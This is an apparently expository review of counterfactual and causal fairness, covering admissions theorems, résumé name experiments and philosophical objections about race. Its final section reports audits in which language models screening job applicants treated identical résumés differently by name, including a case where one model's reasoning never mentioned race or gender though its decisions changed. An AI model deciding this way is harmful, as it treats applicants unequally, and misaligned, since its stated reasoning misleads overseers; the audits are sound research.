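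### Fair predictions that differ between groups

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the protected attribute shares no causes with anything else in the causal diagram and the predictor uses only background factors. With other diagrams, a counterfactually fair predictor can lack parity. In the COMPAS audit by Rho and colleagues, for example, the score was counterfactually fair by race under the audit's diagram despite the large gap between groups. Versions of the definition that exempt some causal paths do not guarantee parity either.

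Even with the simpler diagram, it is a strong assumption that background factors are independent of group. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that researchers normally expect this to hold only in a randomised trial, where random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike. For the law school, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same grades and scores as the women who actually applied. But some of those men might then never have gone to college or taken the LSAT.

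They illustrate the problem with a disability that halves the time a person can study. For example, suppose ability runs from 1 to 4, and each level is equally common among people with and without the disability. People without it apply to law school if their ability is at least 2, so these applicants average 3. People with the disability manage to apply only if their ability is 4.

A predictor that scores applicants by ability is counterfactually fair, because the disability does not change anyone's ability. It gives disabled applicants an average score of 4 and the others an average of 3, so it violates parity. A school that fitted a causal model to applicants alone, and assumed that ability was independent of disability, would miss the disabled applicants' higher average ability and rate them no higher, on average, than the others.

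Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor can still recognise them. If the causal model says that the disability never raises anyone's grades, a disabled applicant will score at least as high as another applicant with identical grades. That is true, but the adjustment may still be too small. If the school wrongly assumes that the two groups have the same average ability, it will underestimate how much the disabled applicants overcame.

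### A score in two possible worlds

Silva objects that the converse theorem treats an estimated quantity as a real cause, a mistake philosophers call reification. A school that admits the top tenth of group 1 by exam score and a random tenth of group 0 satisfies demographic parity exactly. Under the proof's construction, everyone admitted from group 0 gets the background factor "admitted", which implies that they would also have been admitted as members of group 1. But the label only records the school's decision. Many of these students would have missed the cut-off in group 1, and a top scorer in group 1 would have had only a one-in-ten chance in group 0. Kusner and colleagues wanted hidden factors to come from explicit domain knowledge, which gives them a meaning independent of the predictor.

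The equivalence can fail even with a more sensible predictor. Suppose an exam score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the school uses the score itself as its prediction. Parity holds perfectly. Each person has a score X₀ in the world where they belong to group 0 and a score X₁ in the world where they belong to group 1. Let r be the correlation between the two scores, and assume that the pair is jointly normal. Then

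X₁ = rX₀ + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is random variation with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to X₀. The variance of X₁ is r² + (1 − r²) = 1, so the scores in group 1 have the same distribution whatever r is.

For someone in group 0 with an actual score of 1, the counterfactual score has mean r and variance 1 − r². (Silva's note gives the means of the two scores as 1, but its formula holds only if they are 0.)

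| r | Mean of counterfactual score | Standard deviation | Chance that it is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 100% |

The actual prediction is 1 with certainty, so the predictor is counterfactually fair only if r = 1. Three of these rows correspond to ways of computing Ana's GPA in the other group. The additive model has r = 1, the mirror model has r = −1, and a model that draws luck again has r = 0.5 if luck accounts for half the variation in residuals.

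No data can determine r, since each person has only one observed score. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions in general, two models with different values of r can generate identical observable data but imply different expected counterfactuals. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), the measures behind counterfactual fairness cannot be computed from observational data even when the whole causal diagram is known.

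A simulation contains both outcomes, because a program can compute a simulated person's score in each world. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes training a model on such simulated people. A model can learn r this way, but the value it learns depends on the simulator's equations, and someone still has to decide whether those equations describe real applicants.

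Silva concedes that parity sometimes leads to a counterfactually fair predictor. If X = A + e, and e is the same for a person in the actual and counterfactual worlds, then a linear predictor with parity must be a function of X − A. This equals e, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues' residual method assumes equations of this type, so Rosenblatt and Witter's claim has some force against it. But the conclusion depends on e staying the same, which amounts to assuming r = 1.

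### Matching the group measure to the bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, asked which group fairness measure corresponds to counterfactual fairness when one knows how the training data became biased. They assume that the protected attribute does not affect the true outcome and has no causes in common with other variables. They also assume that, among people with the same protected attribute, the recorded features predict the outcome only through the parts that the attribute does not influence. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only those parts. They consider three kinds of bias.

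**Measurement error** means that the attribute distorts the recorded outcome. For example, race might affect whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one. The features that race does not affect then have the same distribution in every racial group, and so do predictions based on them. In this case, counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity.

**Selection on the label** occurs when the attribute and the outcome both affect who enters the data. For example, people with a disease are more likely to have lab tests, and so are richer people. Wealth and disease therefore become associated among those tested, so fair predictions can differ between rich and poor. But they have the same distribution for rich and poor people with the same disease status. This is equalised odds, the stricter version of equality of opportunity.

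**Selection on predictors** occurs when the attribute and the features affect who enters the data. For example, a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, who may differ from other people in finances and group membership. The unaffected features can then differ between groups, but customers with the same features are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Under this kind of selection, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration. The disabled law applicants fit this pattern because a predictor based on ability gives them higher scores, and a given score means the same thing for everyone.

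To check these results, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias to census data on income. They then measured the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor:

| Bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

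In each row, only the gap for the matching measure is close to zero. A developer who imposed demographic parity on the lab test data would therefore force a fair predictor to change.

They also proved that fairness need not reduce accuracy if the goal is to predict well in an unbiased population. Under selection on predictors, the fair predictor with the lowest training error is the most accurate one in that population. This is because a person with given unaffected features has the same chance of the outcome in the biased data as in the unbiased population. Under selection on the label, the result holds if the outcome is also equally common in both. They found no simple condition for measurement error, since the training data never contain the true outcome.

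In the experiment with selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%), where it matched a model trained on unbiased data. With measurement error, it was also more accurate than the ordinary model on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%), but much less accurate than a model trained on true outcomes (86.7%). With selection on predictors, all the models scored about 87%.

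These figures cast doubt on the usual way of measuring how much accuracy a model loses to become fair. The fair predictors in the law school example were somewhat less accurate, but they were tested against grades that Kusner and colleagues believed race had biased. Nobody knows how accurate they would have been against unbiased grades.

The experiment illustrates the theorems on data built to satisfy their assumptions. Its fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions over the values of the protected attribute, holding the other features fixed. The same kind of averaging failed for the car insurer. Race influenced the preference for red cars, which also carried information about aggression, so the assumption that the protected attribute does not affect the other features did not hold.

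Anthis and Veitch need a further assumption, called faithfulness, to infer counterfactual fairness from a group measure. The assumption is that causal influences do not happen to cancel out exactly. This is often reasonable for data that arise naturally, but less so for a predictor trained to satisfy a group measure, because such training selects for combinations of features whose group differences cancel. Anthis and Veitch suggest using group measures both to detect unfairness and to enforce fairness. Their results are more convincing for detection, particularly with a model that has not been trained to satisfy the measure.

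### What an auditor can test

An auditor can sometimes show from data alone that a predictor is unfair. If the causal diagram implies that fair predictions satisfy parity, and the predictions clearly differ between groups, then either the predictor is not counterfactually fair or the diagram is wrong. The second possibility matters because, in the case of the disabled applicants, an auditor who overlooked how people came to apply would judge a fair predictor unfair.

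Passing the test proves much less. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) work through the simplest case, with two groups and a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender approves half of each group. Group membership might affect no decisions, or every applicant might get the opposite decision in the other group. Both possibilities produce the same data. Approval rates can narrow the range. If the lender approves only 10% of each group, at most 20% of decisions could change. But Fawkes and Evans prove that statistical independence alone places no limit on how many decisions would change.

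They also prove that if every variable is discrete and every recorded feature is a descendant of the protected attribute, then in almost all causal models only constant functions of those features are counterfactually fair. So an auditor who believes that race affects everything in an applicant's file should doubt that a predictor based only on the file is counterfactually fair, unless it gives every applicant the same prediction.

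*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a well-known case. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and an earlier analysis found no significant difference within departments. That analysis ignored factors, such as technical skills, that might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such factors, but assumed that sex shared no causes with department choice or admission and that the sample had no selection bias.

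Under their assumptions, Kusner and colleagues' basic definition implies parity, so the gap in admission rates is enough to show a violation. Whether sex affected decisions other than through the choice of department is harder to establish. If it did not, the share of all male applicants who applied to a given department and were admitted, plus the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same holds with the sexes reversed. A total above 100% would be evidence of discrimination, but Bhadane and colleagues found none in data from the six largest departments and concluded that fairness in this sense was "undecidable". With applicants spread over six departments, the two shares will usually add up to much less than 100%, so a department could discriminate heavily and still pass this test.

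## College admissions under causal fairness rules

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a college with limited places makes its admissions decisions causally fair. They proved that the resulting policies are almost always worse than some alternative, both for people who care about graduation rates and for people who care about diversity. They also proved that counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same had the applicant's race been different, can force a college to admit students by lottery.

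### The simulated applicants

Their example has 100,000 simulated applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group, which represents people historically underrepresented in higher education. The admissions committee sees only race and a test score, T. It does not see educational opportunity, O, or academic preparation, M. The simulation generates all three from these equations:

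O = 1 + noise (0 + noise in the target group)

M = O + noise

T = 50 + 4O + 4M + (O × M) + 7 × noise

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Opportunity raises test scores directly, for example through coaching, and indirectly by improving preparation. The average score is 51 in the target group and 60 outside it.

An applicant's chance of graduating depends on preparation. Someone with M = 0 has a 50% chance if the college admits them. If it rejects them, they still have a 38% chance, because they may go to another college.

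The committee's members all want more graduates and are either neutral or positive about diversity. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant is

chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0).

In this formula, λ is the non-negative value a member places on diversity. A member with λ = 1/4 would be equally happy to admit a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating or an applicant outside that group with a 75% chance.

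### Blocking one path and allowing another

Path-specific fairness is the variant of counterfactual fairness that lets race affect a decision along some causal paths but not others. The simulation has three paths:

- race → decision
- race → opportunity → preparation → test score → decision
- race → opportunity → test score → decision

The committee might allow the path through preparation because students need preparation to do well at college. It might block the path straight from opportunity to the test score, which could reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test. It could leave open the direct path from the protected attribute to the decision, to allow for affirmative action. Other uses of causal fairness rules block the direct path. In an example from *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024), a protected attribute may influence a prediction only through an intermediate variable.

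To measure the effect of the blocked path, the committee changes race along that path alone and keeps the applicant's real race everywhere else. Take a target-group applicant whose noise terms are all zero:

| | Actual values | Race changed on every path | Race changed on the blocked path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test score | 50 | 59 | 54 |

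In the last column, the score reflects the greater opportunity, but preparation is held at its actual value. Race lowers this applicant's score by nine points in total, including four along the blocked path.

Let Π be the set of blocked paths, D the decision (1 for admission), and W the facts about applicants that the rule holds fixed when it compares them. Path-specific fairness requires

P(D(Π, a′) = 1 | W) = P(D = 1 | W)

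for every race a′. The right side is the actual admission rate among applicants with the same W. The left side is the rate they would have had if their race had been a′ along the blocked paths only. If Π contains every path and W is the applicant's whole record, the rule becomes counterfactual fairness.

### A policy that nobody on the committee prefers

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision maker under consideration prefers another policy that needs no more places. For example, suppose the college admits applicants by lottery, each with probability 1/2. It takes about 16,700 people from the target group, and about 62% of those it admits graduate. If it instead admitted the top half of each group by test score, it would take as many people from the target group, and roughly three quarters of its students would graduate. It could then admit a few more target-group applicants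 and a few fewer others, and have both more target-group students and a higher graduation rate than under the lottery.

Undominated policies set a separate cut-off for each group. The committee's members agree that, within a group, the applicants most likely to graduate should be admitted first, and they disagree only about where to put the cut-offs.

Nilforoshan and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that, for almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of three causal rules is strongly Pareto dominated. The first rule is path-specific fairness. The second, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who would not. The third, conditional principal fairness, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who share the same W, the same outcome if admitted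 and the same outcome if rejected.

The proof works because there are more requirements than cut-offs. With two groups, the college sets two cut-offs. Once it sets one, the number of places determines the other. Requiring equal admission rates among would-be graduates then determines the first, so admission rates among would-be non-graduates can match only by coincidence. "Almost every" excludes such coincidences, which are as unlikely as a dart landing on the exact centre of a board.

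A less demanding rule, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. An undominated policy can sometimes satisfy this rule, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that none can in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate, including their own example.

The theorem assumes that decision makers agree on how to rank people within each group and on which people are worth admitting at all. The values they assign must also vary smoothly across applicants, because more policies can be undominated if many applicants share the same value. For path-specific fairness, W must take a finite number of values, at least two of which can occur in every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the critique to non-causal definitions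 of fairness. It also notes that the theorem's conditions fail when W is the whole record, as it is for counterfactual fairness. The lottery theorem covers that case.

### Why admission becomes a lottery

The finite version of the lottery theorem needs only two groups and two scores. Imagine that everyone has one score they would get as a member of the target group and another they would get outside it. Out of every 100 people, in either group:

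| | High score outside the target group | Low score outside the target group |
|---|---|---|
| High score in the target group | 40 | 10 |
| Low score in the target group | 20 | 30 |

Half of the target group scores high, and 80% of those people would also have scored high outside it. Let t_H and t_L be the admission probabilities for high and low scorers in the target group, and n_H and n_L the probabilities for those outside it. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's admission probability to equal the average probability they would have had in the other group:

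t_H = 0.8 n_H + 0.2 n_L

t_L = 0.4 n_H + 0.6 n_L

n_H = ⅔ t_H + ⅓ t_L

n_L = ¼ t_H + ¾ t_L

Admitting every high scorer and no low scorers breaks the fairness rule, because a high scorer outside the target group is certain to be admitted but would have had only a 67% chance if they had belonged to the target group.

Every unequal policy fails. Suppose n_H is the largest of the four probabilities. In the third equation, n_H is an average of t_H and t_L, neither of which is larger than n_H. If either were smaller, the average would be below n_H, so both must equal n_H. In the fourth equation, n_L is also an average of t_H and t_L, so it has the same value. The same argument works whichever probability is largest. All four must therefore be equal, and with places for half the applicants, everyone gets a 50% chance.

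The argument requires every weight to be positive, meaning that people with any given score must have some chance of each possible score in the other group. Under Nilforoshan and colleagues' general theorem, applicants who match on everything race does not affect must then have the same chance of admission. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select people by age but not by test score.

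They report that path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery when the only blocked path runs from race through opportunity straight to the test score. That does not follow from their illustration of the definition, where the direct path from race to the decision keeps the applicant's real race. On that reading, each average covers only scores within the applicant's own group, so everyone in a group must have the same chance of admission, but that chance can differ between groups. A committee with λ = 1/4 would admit the whole target group and a random quarter of everyone else. This policy is still dominated, because the committee could replace the random quarter with the highest-scoring quarter.

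### How fragile the lottery result is

Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception. If belonging to the target group lowered every score by exactly c points, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting that group's cut-off c points lower. They expect this to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

However, their own simulation would fall under the exception if one term, O × M, were removed from the equation for test scores. Moving someone out of the target group adds exactly 1 to their opportunity and 1 to their preparation, so without that term it would add exactly 8 points to everyone's score. The college could then admit the top half of each group by setting cut-offs 8 points apart, and this policy would be counterfactually fair and undominated. With the O × M term, the gain is 9 + O + M points, which varies from person to person,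 and only the lottery is counterfactually fair.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, give an example in which applicants' grades are normally distributed and depend on ability, a bias against or in favour of their group, and noise. Only a policy that ignores both grades and group is counterfactually fair, unless the noise an applicant would have in one group is perfectly correlated with the noise they would have in the other. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this the wrong result. They would instead correct each grade for the bias and admit applicants whose corrected grade is high enough.

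Suppose scores are normally distributed and the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds is 0.99. If the college admitted the top half of each group, about 95.5% of applicants would get the same decision in both worlds, but the policy would still violate exact counterfactual fairness. If the correlation were 1, the same policy would satisfy it. As with Ana's grades, no data can determine the correlation, so the college could never find out whether its policy was counterfactually fair.

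A rule that tolerated a changed decision for one applicant in twenty would allow this policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate rules. That may be true of the dominance result. The lottery proof, however, relies on exact equality, so it is a good reason to reject exact counterfactual fairness for decisions like these but a much weaker reason to reject approximate versions.

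### Whose preferences count

The dominance theorem also depends on an assumption about what decision makers want. Someone who thinks race should not affect admissions, whatever the consequences, does not have the preferences the theorem assumes, and will not be persuaded by hearing that another policy produces more graduates and more diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that one might favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust, which improves later outcomes, but they reply that advocates of the formal definitions have often not explained the ethical case for them. This reply is reasonable, but it is a philosophical argument and not part of the proof.

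The committee's goal also matters. It values an applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, even if they would probably have graduated anyway. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38% to 50% for someone with M = 0, but only from 92% to 95% for someone with M = 3. A committee that wanted to help applicants most would often prefer the first person, whereas Nilforoshan and colleagues' committee prefers the second. The theorem allows many kinds of preferences, so it can apply to a committee whose members all value the benefit of admission. It does not cover a committee divided between these two goals, because its members would rank people in the same group differently.

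Some researchers have built fairness measures around this benefit. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) starts with how much a decision would help each person, then examines which causal paths explain any difference in benefit between groups. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses the simulated college again to compare each group's graduation rate under a policy with its rate if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies satisfy this test perfectly, so the dominance result does not apply to every causal definition of fairness.

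### Replies from researchers who use causal models

Silva defends counterfactual fairness by separating predictions from decisions. Developers can look for the most accurate predictor that the definition permits, and the college can then pursue other aims in its decisions, such as a minimum intake from some background. This answers the complaint about diversity better than the complaint about lotteries. In cases like the simulated college, an exactly fair predictor gives everyone the same prediction, so the college has no academic basis for its decisions.

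Silva also questions whether colleges should treat graduation rates as fixed. A disadvantage that lowers someone's test score may continue after they enrol. A college could reduce the harm of failing, for example by helping students transfer to a programme that suits them better, instead of rejecting people whose circumstances make them less likely to graduate.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that causal fairness almost always reduces accuracy, and propose measuring the accuracy lost by blocking each path separately. Suppose two groups are the same size, and belonging to one raises an outcome by 1 directly and by another 1 through education. Within each group, education has a variance of 1, and each unit of it raises the outcome by 1. Blocking the direct path halves the gap between the groups' average predictions, from 2 to 1, and adds 0.5 to the mean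 squared error. Blocking the path through education as well removes the other half of the gap but adds another 2.5 to the error, five times as much as the first step. (Their formula would give 2 for this second increase, because it omits a factor of two from one term.)

This calculation can inform legal decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that US employment law may let an employer use a feature correlated with race if no practice that discriminates less would serve the business equally well. Someone must still decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to block a path.

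Like the critics, Jørgensen and colleagues would rather change what the college values than restrict its policies, but they object that Nilforoshan and colleagues leave λ arbitrary. They propose choosing "essential" features, which the college could legitimately use even if they were strongly correlated with race. They then adjust the college's goals until someone who knew those features would gain nothing by also knowing an applicant's race.

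They tested this on 100,000 simulated applicants to a mathematics department, a third of them from a minority group, with places for half. The department could see each applicant's group, test score and a score for their résumé. When Jørgensen and colleagues treated the test score as the essential feature, their method gave minority applicants an advantage of 0.07 on the scale where a graduate counts as 1:

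| | Original goal | Adjusted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The department's policy produced 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority group. The policy was not dominated, because it maximised a goal that included both graduation and diversity. Choosing graduation as the essential feature would have required no adjustment. The method replaces an arbitrary λ with a choice of essential features, which is easier to debate but still a value judgement.

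### Race as an input under US law

Using race to remove the effects of race may also be illegal in the United States. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives. Calleros, in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, argues that they can also assess individual character traits, including those rooted in an applicant's own experiences. The residual method from the law school example does not fit this exception well, because it raised Ana's prediction based on her group's average grades rather than on what had happened to her. *Race-Aware Algorithms* observes that designers must take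 race into account to build fair algorithms, which has led scholars to question whether such algorithms are legal. *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA* examines a similar problem, American courts' use of racial statistics on life expectancy and earnings to set damages, and argues that this practice had severe constitutional defects even before the ruling. The ruling is equally an obstacle to the policies Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer, which use a different cut-off for each race. The lottery does not use race, so it is easier to reconcile with the ruling.

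## Job applications with the name changed

Researchers cannot observe the same applicant as a member of two racial groups, but they can invent applicants with equal qualifications and different names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and randomly gave each one a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. Because the names were random, any systematic difference in the employers' responses had to come from the names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the callback rate in that experiment at about 6.5% for Black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for white names, which means white names received roughly 50% more callbacks.

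Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). Gao and colleagues report a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

This design changes the name and keeps everything else in the file the same, so it needs no causal model of the applicant's life. It suits the question of whether the employer reacts to the name itself, although the same approach was the wrong way to work out what would have happened to the driver of the red car. In the terms of the college example, the experiment measures something close to the direct path from race to the decision. An employer could therefore pass the test and still reject most Black applicants because earlier discrimination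 had reduced their qualifications.

A name is also an imperfect signal of race because, as Keita and colleagues point out, it conveys education, income and citizenship. If employers assume that Lakisha is poorer than Emily, part of the gap in callbacks may be a reaction to class. Whether researchers should subtract that part depends on what race is, and some philosophers and social scientists think the usual interpretation of the experiment relies on a mistaken view of race.

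### Race and sex as social positions

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, made the objection in a 2019 article on the dangers of counterfactual thinking about discrimination. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) sets out her argument. She argues that race consists of social practices, institutions, norms and expectations. Being shut out of certain schools and jobs may be part of what it means to be Black in the American labour market. If so, an experiment that gives a Black Jamal and a white Greg identical résumés removes most of what race consists of and leaves only a surface sign of it.

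The essay adds that researchers compare Emily with Lakisha, and never Katie with Claire. A gap between Katies and Claires would matter less because those names do not mark a social division. If discrimination were only an irrational reaction to an irrelevant detail, both gaps would matter equally. The experiment therefore depends on the social meaning of the names, while the usual interpretation treats race as a trait that can vary with everything else held equal.

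In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the objection at modularity, the assumption in causal models that each arrow in a diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which an intervention can change without changing the others. The counterfactuals for the red-car driver and the college applicants both rely on this assumption.

They argue that modularity fails when features are related constitutively rather than causally. A cause exists independently of its effect and comes before it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive feature is part of what makes a thing what it is, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If a chemist takes away one hydrogen atom, what remains is a hydroxide ion, and we can learn nothing from its behaviour about how water would behave with a part missing.

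Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a researcher draws arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to attendance at Sunday Mass. Under modularity, the researcher could replace Mass with Saturday services at a temple, for all Catholics, and assume that "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or doubt the pope, but they claim that the category has its effects because its features occur together.

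They say the same about sex in the Berkeley admissions case, where the usual diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They call maths "a male-y thing" because more men than women apply to study it and people associate it with men, and they count this as part of the social meaning of being male. Asking how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study maths therefore means imagining a society where sex means something else, and the answer may not show whether Berkeley discriminates in our own society.

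The same paper discusses rejecting job applicants because they have attached earlobes. This would be irrational, and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people came to judge which careers suited someone by their earlobes, rejecting applicants for them would become discrimination in the same sense. A model that represents sex as a bodily trait separate from its social "effects" cannot account for this difference.

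Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could make sense of the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." If races do not exist, Nora has no race to change. If history and power created races, in their view nobody can change Nora's race separately from that history. The sentence fits most easily with the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

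### How much the objection rules out

The objection is strongest against models that try to alter a person's past. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes a hypothetical Black student, Jamal, who has a GPA of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and considers who his white counterpart would be. The counterpart could be a Greg with a 3.7 at the same school, a Greg with a 3.9 there if the modeller adds the school's average racial gap, or a Greg with a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby if the modeller uses the national gap. The gaps are facts, but they do not determine which one the modeller should use.

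The correct equations for a causal model would identify one Greg only if they specified whether changing Jamal's race also changes his school. That depends on what counts as changing his race, and this question would remain even if someone could check the equations against data, which is impossible.

The résumé experiment holds up better because it changes only a few letters on a page, which an employer reads with the meanings they have in existing society. It doesn't require anyone to imagine a religion without its practices, such as Catholicism without Mass. But the experiment doesn't support everything usually inferred from it. A gap shows that employers respond to the names, which is good evidence of discrimination but not the whole effect of race, and the absence of a gap doesn't show that an employer treats the groups equally.

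Kasirzadeh and Smart report that Kusner and colleagues defended a narrower claim, that researchers can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how a decision maker perceives it. Changing the name on an application does roughly this. The intervention is then well defined, but it no longer does a large part of what counterfactual fairness was meant to do. A law school's perception of Ana's race cannot have affected her undergraduate grades, so changing it can't show what those grades would have been if she were of another race. For that, the modeller would need the perceptions of every teacher, landlord and employer who had affected her life. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject even the narrower claim, because people do not agree on what they are perceiving when they perceive race.

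Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie". In his version, no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many components and no single intervention obviously controls them all. That conclusion does not follow. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had suggested that researchers treat race as a bundle and study the components that can vary, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a stronger argument than the one Silva answers. They claim that the components have their effects partly because they belong together, so studying them separately may give the wrong answer.

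Suppose a screener deducts 10 points only when a Black name appears together with membership of a Black professional society. A researcher who starts with a résumé that has a white name and no membership will find no effect from changing only the name or adding only the membership. Anyone who studies one component at a time therefore can't claim to have tested for race as a whole, and has to choose which components and combinations to test.

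### Language models as screeners

The experiment is much easier to run on a language model, because researchers can show it the same application under two names without arousing suspicion. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took real résumés from the information technology category of a public collection, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One of the four warned against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

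In simple prompts, the instructions kept gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With a description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all conditions, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

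The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page to test whether they explained the gap, but it stayed about the same.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one test, changing the name and pronouns changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. When one of these résumés, which described a career in military IT, carried the name Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. It treated the lack of experience in modern technology companies as a reason to reject the same applicant under the name Todd Baker.

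Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit in 2026, modelled on the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. They used 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. They gave fourteen models one profile at a time and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The prompt contained no instruction against bias.

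GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results disappear after a correction for testing many models. Six of the fourteen show the range:

| Model | Rate for white names minus rate for Black names (points) | Pairs where only the white name was accepted | Pairs where only the Black name was accepted | Share of pairs with different decisions |
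|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that the later stages of training caused it. The direction of the gaps in newer models is well supported. The claims about a reversal and its cause are more speculative, because the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause.

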